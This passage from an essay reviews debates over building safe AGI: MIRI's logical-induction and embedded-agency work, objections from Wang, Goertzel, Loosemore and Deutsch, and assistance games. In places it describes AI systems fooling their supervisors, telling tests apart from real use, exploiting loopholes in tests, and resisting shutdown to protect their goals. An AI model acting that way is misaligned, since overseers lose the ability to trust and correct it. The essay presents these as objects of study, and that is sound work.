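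It is unclear whether a real machine would face this problem. Like most people, Soares and Fallenstein did not expect an AGI to act only on proofs, but they reported that similar obstacles had turned up in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Stuart Armstrong, however, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The obstacle is most serious for an agent that requires near-certainty, which Yudkowsky wanted because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently carries a 0.1% risk of corrupting the goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. He expected the AI to prove that each change to its own reasoning would add no new risk of this kind, but not to prove anything about the outside world.

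### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent also has to act before it has finished all the relevant calculations. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box is uncertain in the ordinary way. But someone with the full blueprint may still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing its path takes too long. Standard probability theory allows only the first kind of uncertainty.

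A perfect Bayesian already knows every theorem, because the laws of probability require $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, a mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It has no use for evidence about mathematics, but mathematicians do. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident that infinitely many primes come in pairs two apart, but they could not use Bayes' theorem to work out how much more confident to be.

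Their own proposal, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner sets the prices, and computer programs trade at them. A slow process keeps producing proofs, which gradually settle what the shares are worth. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

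Suppose the price of a statement swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A simple program can repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, without ever having more than 40 cents at stake. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle down. Or suppose the reasoner puts a price of 70 cents on "this program outputs 0" and also on "this program outputs 1". A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.40 and will have to pay out at most $1. The reasoner may make this mistake for a while, but if it kept doing so with one program after another, the trader's profits would have no limit. So it has to learn that such claims exclude each other, even before anyone has run the programs.

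The idea resembles the money-pump arguments for expected utility theory, and even more closely the classic argument that a person whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the requirement so that a reasoner with finite time could meet it. The reasoner fails only if an efficient trader can win an unlimited amount from it.

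They also proved that such a reasoner exists by describing an algorithm for one. On day $n$, the algorithm combines the orders of the first $n$ trading programs on a list, capping what each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These daily maximums (half a dollar, a quarter, an eighth and so on) never total more than a dollar, so none of the traders can profit without limit.

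This criterion implies that the reasoner's probabilities converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability and logic. The reasoner never becomes certain of anything that lacks a proof. It learns patterns in mathematics well before it can prove the individual cases. For example, if nobody can find a quick way to predict distant digits of π, it comes to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. It also learns what its current beliefs are and learns to trust its future beliefs over them. This is a probabilistic version of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for systems that rely on proof.

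Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds its prices by brute force, and it has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees concern the long run, and no computable formula can give the day by which the price of a provable statement will have risen above 99 cents for good. Anyone with such a formula for every threshold could determine whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible in general. For an AGI's designers this is a worse defect than slowness, because they could not tell whether the machine's estimate of a plan's safety was sound yet, only that it eventually would be.

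### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) groups these problems under one heading and compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. AIXI is an agent like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it.

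Emmy's head is smaller than her world, so it cannot hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis about that world. Realizability therefore fails, and so do the guarantees that depend on it.

An agent may also be unable to identify its goal in its own model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, whose makers defined diamond as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the machine comes to model the world in terms of quantum physics, the goal no longer refers to anything obvious in that model, and someone has to specify which of its features count as atoms.

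Emmy even has trouble defining what it means to choose. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and knows its own source code. If it already knows that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, so the usual formula for the expected value of taking the $10 divides zero by zero.

An agent that relies on proofs can choose $5 over $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If $P$ were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of $P$ would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if $P$ is provable,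 $P$ is true. The agent can prove this in its own logic, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, and more thinking doesn't correct the mistake.

The program is a toy example, and Demski and Garrabrant chose its default action to expose the flaw. A milder version of the flaw, which doesn't involve proofs, occurs when a bad prior traps AIXI.

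A related difficulty arises when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The copy is bound to make the same move as the agent, but standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while it varies the agent's own. It therefore recommends betrayal, and both do worse than if neither had betrayed. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that respects the logical link between the two moves, but they could not say how it should treat an opponent that makes the same move only 98% of the time.

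Emmy is also made of parts, which can work against her. If she wants to save the world and sets up a sub-agent to raise money for it, the sub-agent may propose plans that raise money but harm the world. Demski and Garrabrant add that she could create such a sub-agent by accident whenever she searches through a large enough space of possible solutions.

People take the $10 without any of this theory, and trained systems can too. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that flawed methods of reasoning about alternatives seemed powerful enough to support smarter-than-human machines. They worried that such machines might systematically act badly even if they had good goals. So the capabilities of trained AI do not refute the agenda, but they do show that developers could ignore it and still build capable systems.

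### The 2013 argument about building safety in

Three outsiders raised this sort of doubt with MIRI in the October 2013 conversation. Holden Karnofsky came with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, defended its strategy.

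Muehlhauser compared an AGI to an autopilot, which engineers design quite differently from software that only has to work. He expected the fastest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and did not expect it to produce the architecture that someone thinking about safety would choose.

Amodei asked at what level this begins to matter. He wanted to know whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system as good as the human visual cortex if Google had built it using statistical learning that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was mostly content with that. He accepted learned parts that only made predictions, but grew nervous when they chose actions, especially actions that changed the AI's own code. He thought a safe architecture could include learned parts, but that nobody could assemble a large system from such parts and then add a safe architecture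 on top. Steinhardt instead saw a sliding scale, in which the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add it. In his view, building safety in from the start needs the least technical work but requires persuading many more developers.

They disagreed more sharply about statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 draws from a barrel have gone well, the next draw from the same barrel probably will too. But a superintelligence would face circumstances and have options that none of its tests had included, so it would be drawing from a different barrel. Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, and that a system too brittle to cope would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky returned to his example of an AI that aims at smiles, which would seem safe until it could produce smiles without making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei called this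 a badly broken AI with a poor model of the world. Yudkowsky said that its model was fine and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI.

Steinhardt argued that an AI that has to predict people will form many concepts about them, and he expected one of these to be what they actually want, as distinct from what someone could trick them into accepting. The remaining problem would be to tie that concept to the AI's actions. Yudkowsky doubted that the concept would form, because a machine that manipulates people needs to know what makes them say yes but doesn't need to distinguish the answers they would endorse on reflection.

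Karnofsky thought that researchers would do better to tackle the hard philosophical problems of AI safety once they had more advanced AI to experiment on. Yudkowsky feared that by then there would be too little time, and that the AI would fool people who relied on supervising it. He imagined asking an AI to design a protein factory to cure malaria and getting a design that included a second AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei replied that the supervisors could ask for the AI's forecasts with and without that component, and would see the two diverge. Yudkowsky said this would work unless somebody had forbidden the AI to look more than a year ahead, believing that to be safer.

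Amodei's reply depends on people being able to read what is inside the machine, which he called the "linchpin" of the debate. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency had also turned out to be much easier. He did not foresee that the machines people would need to read would be neural networks. When he asked about neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?", Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

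The summary that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript records Steinhardt's view that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. So far he has been right. Yudkowsky's point about the barrel has also held up, because when a model can distinguish a test from real use, the two are no longer draws from the same barrel.

### From mathematics to public warning

In October 2016, MIRI (2016) still described its work as basic research towards "a deeper and more formal understanding" of advanced AI, while holding its most ambitious fundraiser to date. At the end of 2020, it reported that a separate, largely unpublished line of research it had begun in 2017 had mostly failed.

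By the time it published the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It still did some technical work but had grown more pessimistic about that work succeeding unless policy gave it more time. One reader asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research organisation could make a difference in policy.

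In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued to the general public, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI development should halt. Soares had co-written the agenda meant to supply the foundations of a designed mind, but such foundations are of little use to developers who, as the book describes it, grow their AI. MIRI's change of course is strong evidence against the timing claim, since the people best placed to finish the design no longer expected to do so before somebody built a dangerous AGI. It is weaker evidence against the design claim, which MIRI never gave up. MIRI wanted to stop AI development partly because nobody understood the systems being developed.

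### What survives, and who continues

Logical induction remains a proved result. Other researchers have taken over the problems of embedded agency, including those who now study versions of AIXI that predict their own actions. Abram Demski has continued the work on tiling. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists his post "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding", and in *Seeking Collaborators* he wrote that nobody was funding the project and invited readers to support him with small donations.

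*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces the proof-based agent with one that maximises expected utility. Löb's theorem is then no longer an obstacle, but an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can still want to rewrite itself. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent can only lose money by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that foresaw the game would therefore change its own decision rule.

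Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything. In one version, the agent picks its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. The proof is easy, because any plan that includes a self-modification has the same value as a plan that produces the same behaviour without one. But the result does not satisfy the Vingean principle, because the agent settles everything in advance and so never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

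In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it presses red. To prove that this agent does not modify itself, Demski and colleagues first had to assume that it never fails to coordinate in this way. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then look for weaker ones.

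They describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that theorems of this kind are still far from yielding much practical advice. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later set of notes, relaxes one of the weaker assumptions, that the agent knows exactly how its future self will choose. If the agent's prediction is slightly wrong, the error carries into the final result without growing, but this does not guarantee that the agent will leave its own design intact.

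## The case for teaching an AGI instead: Wang, Goertzel and Loosemore

Three of MIRI's critics, Pei Wang, Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, were trying to build an AGI themselves. They favoured different architectures, but all doubted that anyone could make a machine friendly by giving it a carefully written goal. Wang and Goertzel thought people would have to teach an AGI its values, and would learn how only by building and studying early versions.

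### Wang: goals drift away from their origins

Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, develops a reasoning program called NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). He put his objections to Luke Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012). His argument starts by defining intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system has to act before it has considered everything relevant, using beliefs that the next observation may overturn. AIXI is never in this position, so Wang rejects conclusions about real AGIs that are based on agents like it.

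In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes original goals, which someone gives to the system, from derivative goals, which the system works out for itself as means to other goals. A goal such as "serve people" is too complex to achieve in a single action, so the system needs derivative goals, and its beliefs at the time determine which ones it adopts. When NARS gets a new goal, it first adjusts a "desire-value", which combines the support a possible event gets from all the goals considered so far. It pursues the event only if this value is high.

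Derivative goals can persist after they stop serving their original purpose. Suppose a care robot has the original goal of keeping an old man healthy. It believes that walking is healthy, so it adopts the goal of getting him to walk every day. A year later, it has built routines around the walks and has no record of why they began. If the man breaks his hip, the robot may keep urging him to walk, even though walking now harms his health. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and also finds it in people, who play games and enjoy music for their own sake, whatever purpose these activities once served.

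In the design Yudkowsky describes in *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI drops a subgoal as soon as it drops the belief that justified it. Wang thinks that a system with limited resources cannot remember where every goal came from and check this whenever it acts. Keeping a goal after its original purpose has gone may also be useful, since other goals may need it later. Wang says that allowing only subgoals the system can prove consistent with its original goals would produce an ordinary computer program that does literally what its users ask.

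If Wang is right, an AGI's original goals determine only part of what it will pursue, and its experience determines the rest. To make it safe, people would mainly have to control its experience, especially early on. Wang calls this education, which *A General Theory of Intelligence* defines as choosing part of a system's experience to shape its goals, beliefs and actions. He does not promise that it will work, because even an AGI with good goals could do damage out of ignorance in a new situation. He also doubts that people could agree on how to specify an AGI's goals, though they would presumably have the same trouble agreeing on a curriculum.

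The argument concludes too quickly that a system that cannot keep track of every goal cannot hold on to any. A forgetful person can still remember a few promises. A machine could likewise use some of its limited resources to regularly check its most influential goals against the original ones. Its goals would still drift, but perhaps slowly enough for someone to notice.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser agreed that an agent's subgoals would change with experience, but he thought its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, would not. He quoted Bostrom's version of Omohundro's argument that an agent has reason to protect its present goals. He added that an adaptable agent can still be predictable in what it achieves. Suppose a superintelligent machine's only goal is to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros.* in half an hour. Nobody can predict every button press, but the machine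 will almost certainly succeed.

This reply assumes that a few goals have permanent authority over the rest. In NARS they do not, because derivative goals can override the original ones. Whether an AGI has final goals to protect therefore depends on its architecture. In 2012, neither man could cite an AGI that would settle the question.

The reply still raises two problems for Wang. His machine has dominant goals at any moment, and if it is clever enough to see that a lesson would change them, it has a reason to avoid the lesson. Its teachers would have to finish before it became that clever. Drift would also erode good values as easily as bad ones, so a lesson learned early might not last.

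The two also disagreed about the order of research. Wang thought that nobody could know how to make an AGI safe before knowing how it worked, and that people would learn most of this by interacting with "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser answered that researchers could already work on some problems, such as how to extract coherent preferences from people. He also pointed out that the approach he found most promising, coherent extrapolated volition, already had the AI learn its values from people. Later developments partly support both men. MIRI's researchers proved results about logical uncertainty without an AGI to study, but developers built highly capable AI without using those results.

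### Would an AGI have a childhood?

*Safe Baby AGI*, by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, describes how such an education might begin. The first AGI would know little when switched on, so it could not charm its supervisors or hide its abilities. The supervisors could watch for signs of danger, such as rapid self-improvement or an interest in warfare, and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable. They would teach it peaceful ways to reach its goals, on the theory that it is unlikely to consider using skills it has never practised. Even if it later wanted to overpower humanity, it would know that it could fail and that a stronger AI might be waiting.

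Bieger and colleagues warn that learning to read, or gaining access to the internet, would give a system vast amounts of knowledge at once, and they want supervisors to prevent such jumps. But developers of today's language models begin by training them on an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about warfare and manipulation, before trying to teach them good conduct.

Readers of the Muehlhauser-Wang exchange argued about another weakness in the comparison with children. One wrote that people are terrible at educating children, and that an AGI would also lack the predictable drives and physical limits that keep most adults in check. Another replied that children on average grow up to be average people, and seldom become Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. Parents also rely on dispositions that a child inherits, such as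 a wish for approval. Wang himself says that an AGI's initial motivations need not resemble a human's, so someone would have to design the dispositions that make it teachable.

### Goertzel against "provably non-dangerous AGI"

Goertzel had once held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008. In 2010 he published an essay, carried by the technology-ethics institute IEET, against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who progresses towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race.

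He could not find a careful argument for the claim, so he built one from four premises. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly. Human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon diverge into something with no respect for people. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, in a "hard takeoff". An AGI that did so would probably not respect people's right to exist unless it started from a provably friendly design.

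Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were robust because they had already changed many times. He expected AGI to progress somewhat gradually to the level of a highly intelligent person, with no hard takeoff before it had obviously reached that level. He accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity, but said that showing a disaster is possible is different from showing that it is likely.

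He then gave three reasons to doubt that anyone could supply the proof. The first is that a proof about a real machine has to assume something about physics, and a later theory might make the proof irrelevant. This is true, but it is a limited objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, because he asked for proofs only about the AI's changes to its own reasoning. Such a proof still assumes that the computer works as described, but a new theory of gravity is unlikely to change how an existing chip adds two numbers.

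His second reason is that nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. People understand their values largely through habit, empathy and remembered experience, and find it hard to put them into words. A proof that an AGI will always pursue goal G is little help if nobody can write down the right G. This objection is much harder to answer, and Yudkowsky's trouble defining an extrapolated volition supports it. Goertzel concluded that an AGI would learn human values best by interacting with people, though he admitted this offers no guarantee either.

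The third reason concerns computing power. Goertzel strongly suspected that any system with realistic computing power would have to be partly unpredictable to be highly intelligent. His evidence included his own design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture), a shell around another AGI program that uses a narrower AI to estimate probabilities. He argued informally that GOLEM might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He considered it closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but it would waste far too much computation for anyone to build it.

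One impractical design does not show that every safe design is impractical. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence's actions would be unpredictable, but he hoped its makers could know its goals, as Deep Blue's makers knew its goal without knowing its next move. Goertzel's third reason therefore works only if the superintelligence's goals are unpredictable too, which Wang tried to show.

Goertzel proposed experiments in place of proof. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. In MIRI's 2013 conversation, Karnofsky made a similar case for experimenting first. The plan depends on early systems being harmless and behaving enough like later ones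 to be a fair guide to them.

### Is Bayes still the ideal for a limited mind?

Goertzel also questioned the rationality claim in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He discussed axioms by the physicist Richard Cox, which people use to argue that degrees of belief must follow the laws of probability. One axiom requires that different routes to the same conclusion give the same answer. For instance, a diagnostic program should reach the same probability of illness whether it considers the symptoms or the blood test first. Goertzel objected that only a mind with unlimited computing power could always do this. A real program that has to stop early may reach a different probability depending on which it considers first.

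Muehlhauser replied that perfect Bayesian reasoning is an ideal that finite minds can approximate, and that science works better than faith because it comes closer to that ideal. He said that he would build an AI to use computable approximations of Solomonoff induction. Goertzel himself used probability in OpenCog, where he combined Probabilistic Logic Networks, a system he had invented, with other methods. But he argued that the axioms don't prove that a limited machine should prefer the nearest approximation to Bayes over some other method. Muehlhauser's answer does not supply that proof, although the ideal can still be useful to a designer without it.

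### Goals that grow back

Goertzel (2026) returns to goal stability in *Goals That Grow Back*, where he proposes testing a system by deleting the place where its goal is written and seeing what happens. He says that in most present-day AI nothing would restore the goal, because it sits in a prompt or a reward function, where someone could also swap it for the opposite. A person's honesty, by contrast, affects what she notices, remembers and finds easy, so the rest of her mind would rebuild it. Goertzel says that a system "possesses" a goal if its ordinary workings restore the goal after damage.

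His mathematics uses an imaginary dial that reads zero when the goal is secure and rises as damage accumulates. Suppose each round of self-modification adds 2 units, and repair then halves the total. The reading after each repair rises towards 2 but never passes it. If repair instead removes only 1 unit each time, the reading rises by 1 per round and reaches 100 after 100 rounds, even though no single step looks alarming. This matters for Yudkowsky's worry about small risks adding up over 1,000 rewrites, because his calculation assumes that nothing ever repairs a corrupted goal.

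Goertzel proposes copying a system into a sandbox, damaging its goals there and timing the recovery. These experiments had not yet been run when he wrote the essay. The theory covers only whether a goal lasts, not whether the goal is good, and a bad goal that grows back would be worse than one that people can delete. The theory also brings Goertzel closer to the designers he criticised in 2010, because someone has to specify the goal that the dial measures and build the repair rules.

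### Loosemore and the nanny with a dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, went further than the other two and called the standard disaster stories incoherent. In one, a superintelligence built to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another, it fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Loosemore asked how a machine could be clever enough to overpower humanity and still mistake either of these for happiness.

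Loosemore traced the stories to an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its calculations short. If its programmers told it that the drip plan was obviously a mistake, it would have good reason to suspect a fault in its own reasoning, but in the stories it has to carry on anyway. He thought that a machine with this contradiction in its design would notice it and rewrite itself.

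Loosemore attributed the problem to architectures in which each symbol has a clear meaning and the system chooses actions by explicitly calculating expected utility. His alternative, "swarm relaxation", has many simple elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single element contains the goal, so no single error can corrupt it, and many constraints would count against a plan that conflicts with most of what the system knows about people. He said that no working human-level system of the first kind existed, while about seven billion people were examples of the second.

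A critic in the discussion thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* answered that Yudkowsky assumes no such doctrine. In the critic's reading, the nanny understands that its programmers hate the plan, but carries on because they gave it the goal of making people happy rather than the goal of doing what its programmers want.

Two nannies with the same beliefs can act differently if their designers gave them different utility functions. Suppose the nanny gives the drip a utility of 100 and ordinary life 60, and the protests lower its estimate of the probability that the programmers wanted the drip from 50% to 0.1%. If its utility depends only on dopamine, the drip still scores 100 and the nanny still chooses it. If its utility depends on what the programmers meant, with 100 for a drip they wanted and −100 for one they did not, the drip's expected utility is 0.001 ×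 100 − 0.999 × 100 = −99.8, and the nanny leaves people alone.

The critic is right that understanding an intention does not create a motive to follow it. Loosemore's nanny would rewrite itself only if it already cared about what its makers meant. Yudkowsky had tried to build in roughly that concern with external reference semantics. Loosemore called the critic's answer a restatement of the incoherence. He defined the doctrine as sticking to the literal goal despite overwhelming evidence that this defeats the goal's purpose. But "purpose" here means the programmers' purpose, which the machine need not share.

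Loosemore has a better argument about safeguards. Yudkowsky had considered code that checks the AI's plans with its programmers, and worried that the AI might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why it wouldn't first check whether they wanted to be rewired. If every action has to pass the check, rewiring people without asking breaks the rule. Yudkowsky's worry applies to a different design, in which the AI tries to maximise the programmers' approval. Someone would still have to define "action" and "ask" so that the machine could not get around the check.

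In the same thread, Loosemore conceded that certain planning systems would produce the crazy behaviour in the stories. He was not worried, because he thought a system that behaved so incoherently throughout its development would never learn enough to outwit humanity. Experience with trained systems can test this prediction.

### Deutsch: where do new ideas come from?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, objects to Bayesian design on different grounds. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that Bayesian updating can adjust or choose between existing guesses but cannot produce a new one. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make bold conjectures and then criticise them. On this view, a mind that only updated probabilities would never have thought of evolution or relativity.

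Deutsch gives the example of a calendar. For thousands of days he saw years that began with "19", and he was not surprised when they changed to "20", because he had an explanation of how calendars work and was not extrapolating from the pattern. A Bayesian in the thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* replied that a program shown every year from 1900 to 1999 could learn how digits roll over, and would then find 2000 plausible. The Bayesian also pointed out that Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis, so it never has to invent one.

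This answers Deutsch in principle, but in practice no machine can try every hypothesis. Another reader observed that calling creativity "just search" is like calling dark matter "just physics". Bayes' theorem gives a real system a way to judge the hypotheses it has, but the system needs something else to propose good ones. A designer can accept this and still use Bayesian updating to judge hypotheses.

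In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, Deutsch also denies that science aims at high probabilities. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain much of what physicists understand. A Bayesian can reply that people value theories for other qualities besides their probability of being true, and can still be confident that each theory is approximately right within its own range. Deutsch is criticizing a philosophy of science, and an AI that uses probabilities to choose its actions does not depend on that philosophy.

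Deutsch also argues about safety that an AGI would be a person, able to question any goal, so nobody could prove in advance what it would never think. In his 2012 essay, abridged by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that a program whose thinking cannot violate fixed constraints lacks creativity, the defining attribute of a person. He would raise AGIs as members of an open society with full rights, and he expects enslaved ones to rebel. But a designer can limit what a machine does without limiting what it thinks, as laws do for people. Deutsch's confidence that a well-raised AGI would generally be decent also relies on the comparison with human children.

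### What trained systems show

Today's capable AI came from training on data and rewards, which neither side had planned on. No one has built an AGI by writing out its utility function or by teaching a copy of NARS. Wang still presents NARS as a fundamentally different vision of AGI from language models, and told Pang (2025), in *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang*, that whether the popular approach can lead to AGI is still an open debate. Loosemore's proposed architecture is the closest to today's AI, since a neural network also consists of many simple elements with no clear individual meaning. Deutsch did worse, writing in 2019 that AGI developers would have to abandon the method of training programs to meet a testable objective. That method has produced AI that finds new mathematics, though he could answer that a proof is easier to test than an explanation.

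Developers do now try to teach values. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) presents a document that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains in prose why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This is much closer to the education Wang proposed than to a utility function. But the constitution also tells Claude to put safety first when aims conflict, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Yudkowsky gave the same reason in 2001 for wanting an AI that would let its makers correct it.

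In everyday use, language models usually interpret requests as the user intended, although nobody wrote down the models' goals as a formula. This gives some support to the case for teaching an AGI, but it does not show which part of their training causes this behavior, or that they would behave as well with far more power.

Loosemore predicted that a machine which pursues its goals in absurd ways would be too incoherent to become capable. Bengio and colleagues reported evidence that counts against this: capable models exploit loopholes in the tests people set them. Exploiting a loophole is far less extreme than drugging humanity, but a model can evidently be useful and still sometimes defeat the purpose of its task.

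Even a low failure rate would fall well short of the assurance that explicit designers wanted. If an agent cheated in 1% of runs, and the runs were independent, it would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. The designers can also point to Mazeika and colleagues, who found values in GPT-4o that no one had meant to teach. Wang would expect such surprises from any system that learns, but they are awkward for a theory that relies on education for safety. Good behaviour also doesn't show whether a model has adopted honesty as a value or has learned to behave well in situations that resemble a test. Goertzel's proposal to damage a goal and see whether it returns might help distinguish the two, if researchers could find the goal inside a neural network.

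## Assistance games: an agent that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a design that borrows from both sides of this dispute. Like Wang and Goertzel, he wants a machine to learn from people what they value. But he also wants its makers to specify, in terms of probability and utility, how it learns and how it behaves while it is still unsure of those values.

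Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives developers three principles. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. In 2001, Yudkowsky had treated programmers' statements as evidence about an uncertain goal. Russell and his colleagues turned a similar idea into a game they could prove theorems about.

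### The rules of the game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and share the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants, and only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior over its possible values and updates it by watching the human. The aim is to find the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward:

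$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two players' actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as in AIXI's formula.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models to give answers that human raters prefer. A model trained that way can score higher by fooling the raters. In an assistance game, fooling the human doesn't raise the score, because the score depends on what the human really wants.

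Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a small example of how behaviour becomes evidence. A human and a robot have stacked one block on another and will add one more each. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. She puts her block at the side. If she wants the wide shape, she had to do this. If she wants the tall one, she could have started with either block, so the robot gives this move a probability of one half. If $b$ is the robot's prior for the wide shape, Bayes' theorem gives

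$$P(\text{wide}\mid\text{side})=\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If the robot's prior for the wide shape is 50%, it rises to 67%. But a prior of 20% rises only to 33%, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If she had put her own block on top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also makes the tall shape. She cannot get the wide shape whenever the robot's prior for it is below one third.

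To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat the human's move as a deliberate hint. A human who wants the tall shape and knows that the robot is watching would put her block on top, because a block at the side is ambiguous. If she puts it at the side, the robot therefore becomes certain that she wants the wide shape, whatever its prior. They prove that this works when every goal has its own hint, hinting takes no extra effort, and the human is perfectly rational. A person who wanted the tall shape but added her blocks in no particular order would mislead this robot half the time.

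### The off-switch game

Omohundro's chess robot resists anyone who tries to switch it off because it is certain of its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered a robot that is unsure of its goal. This robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

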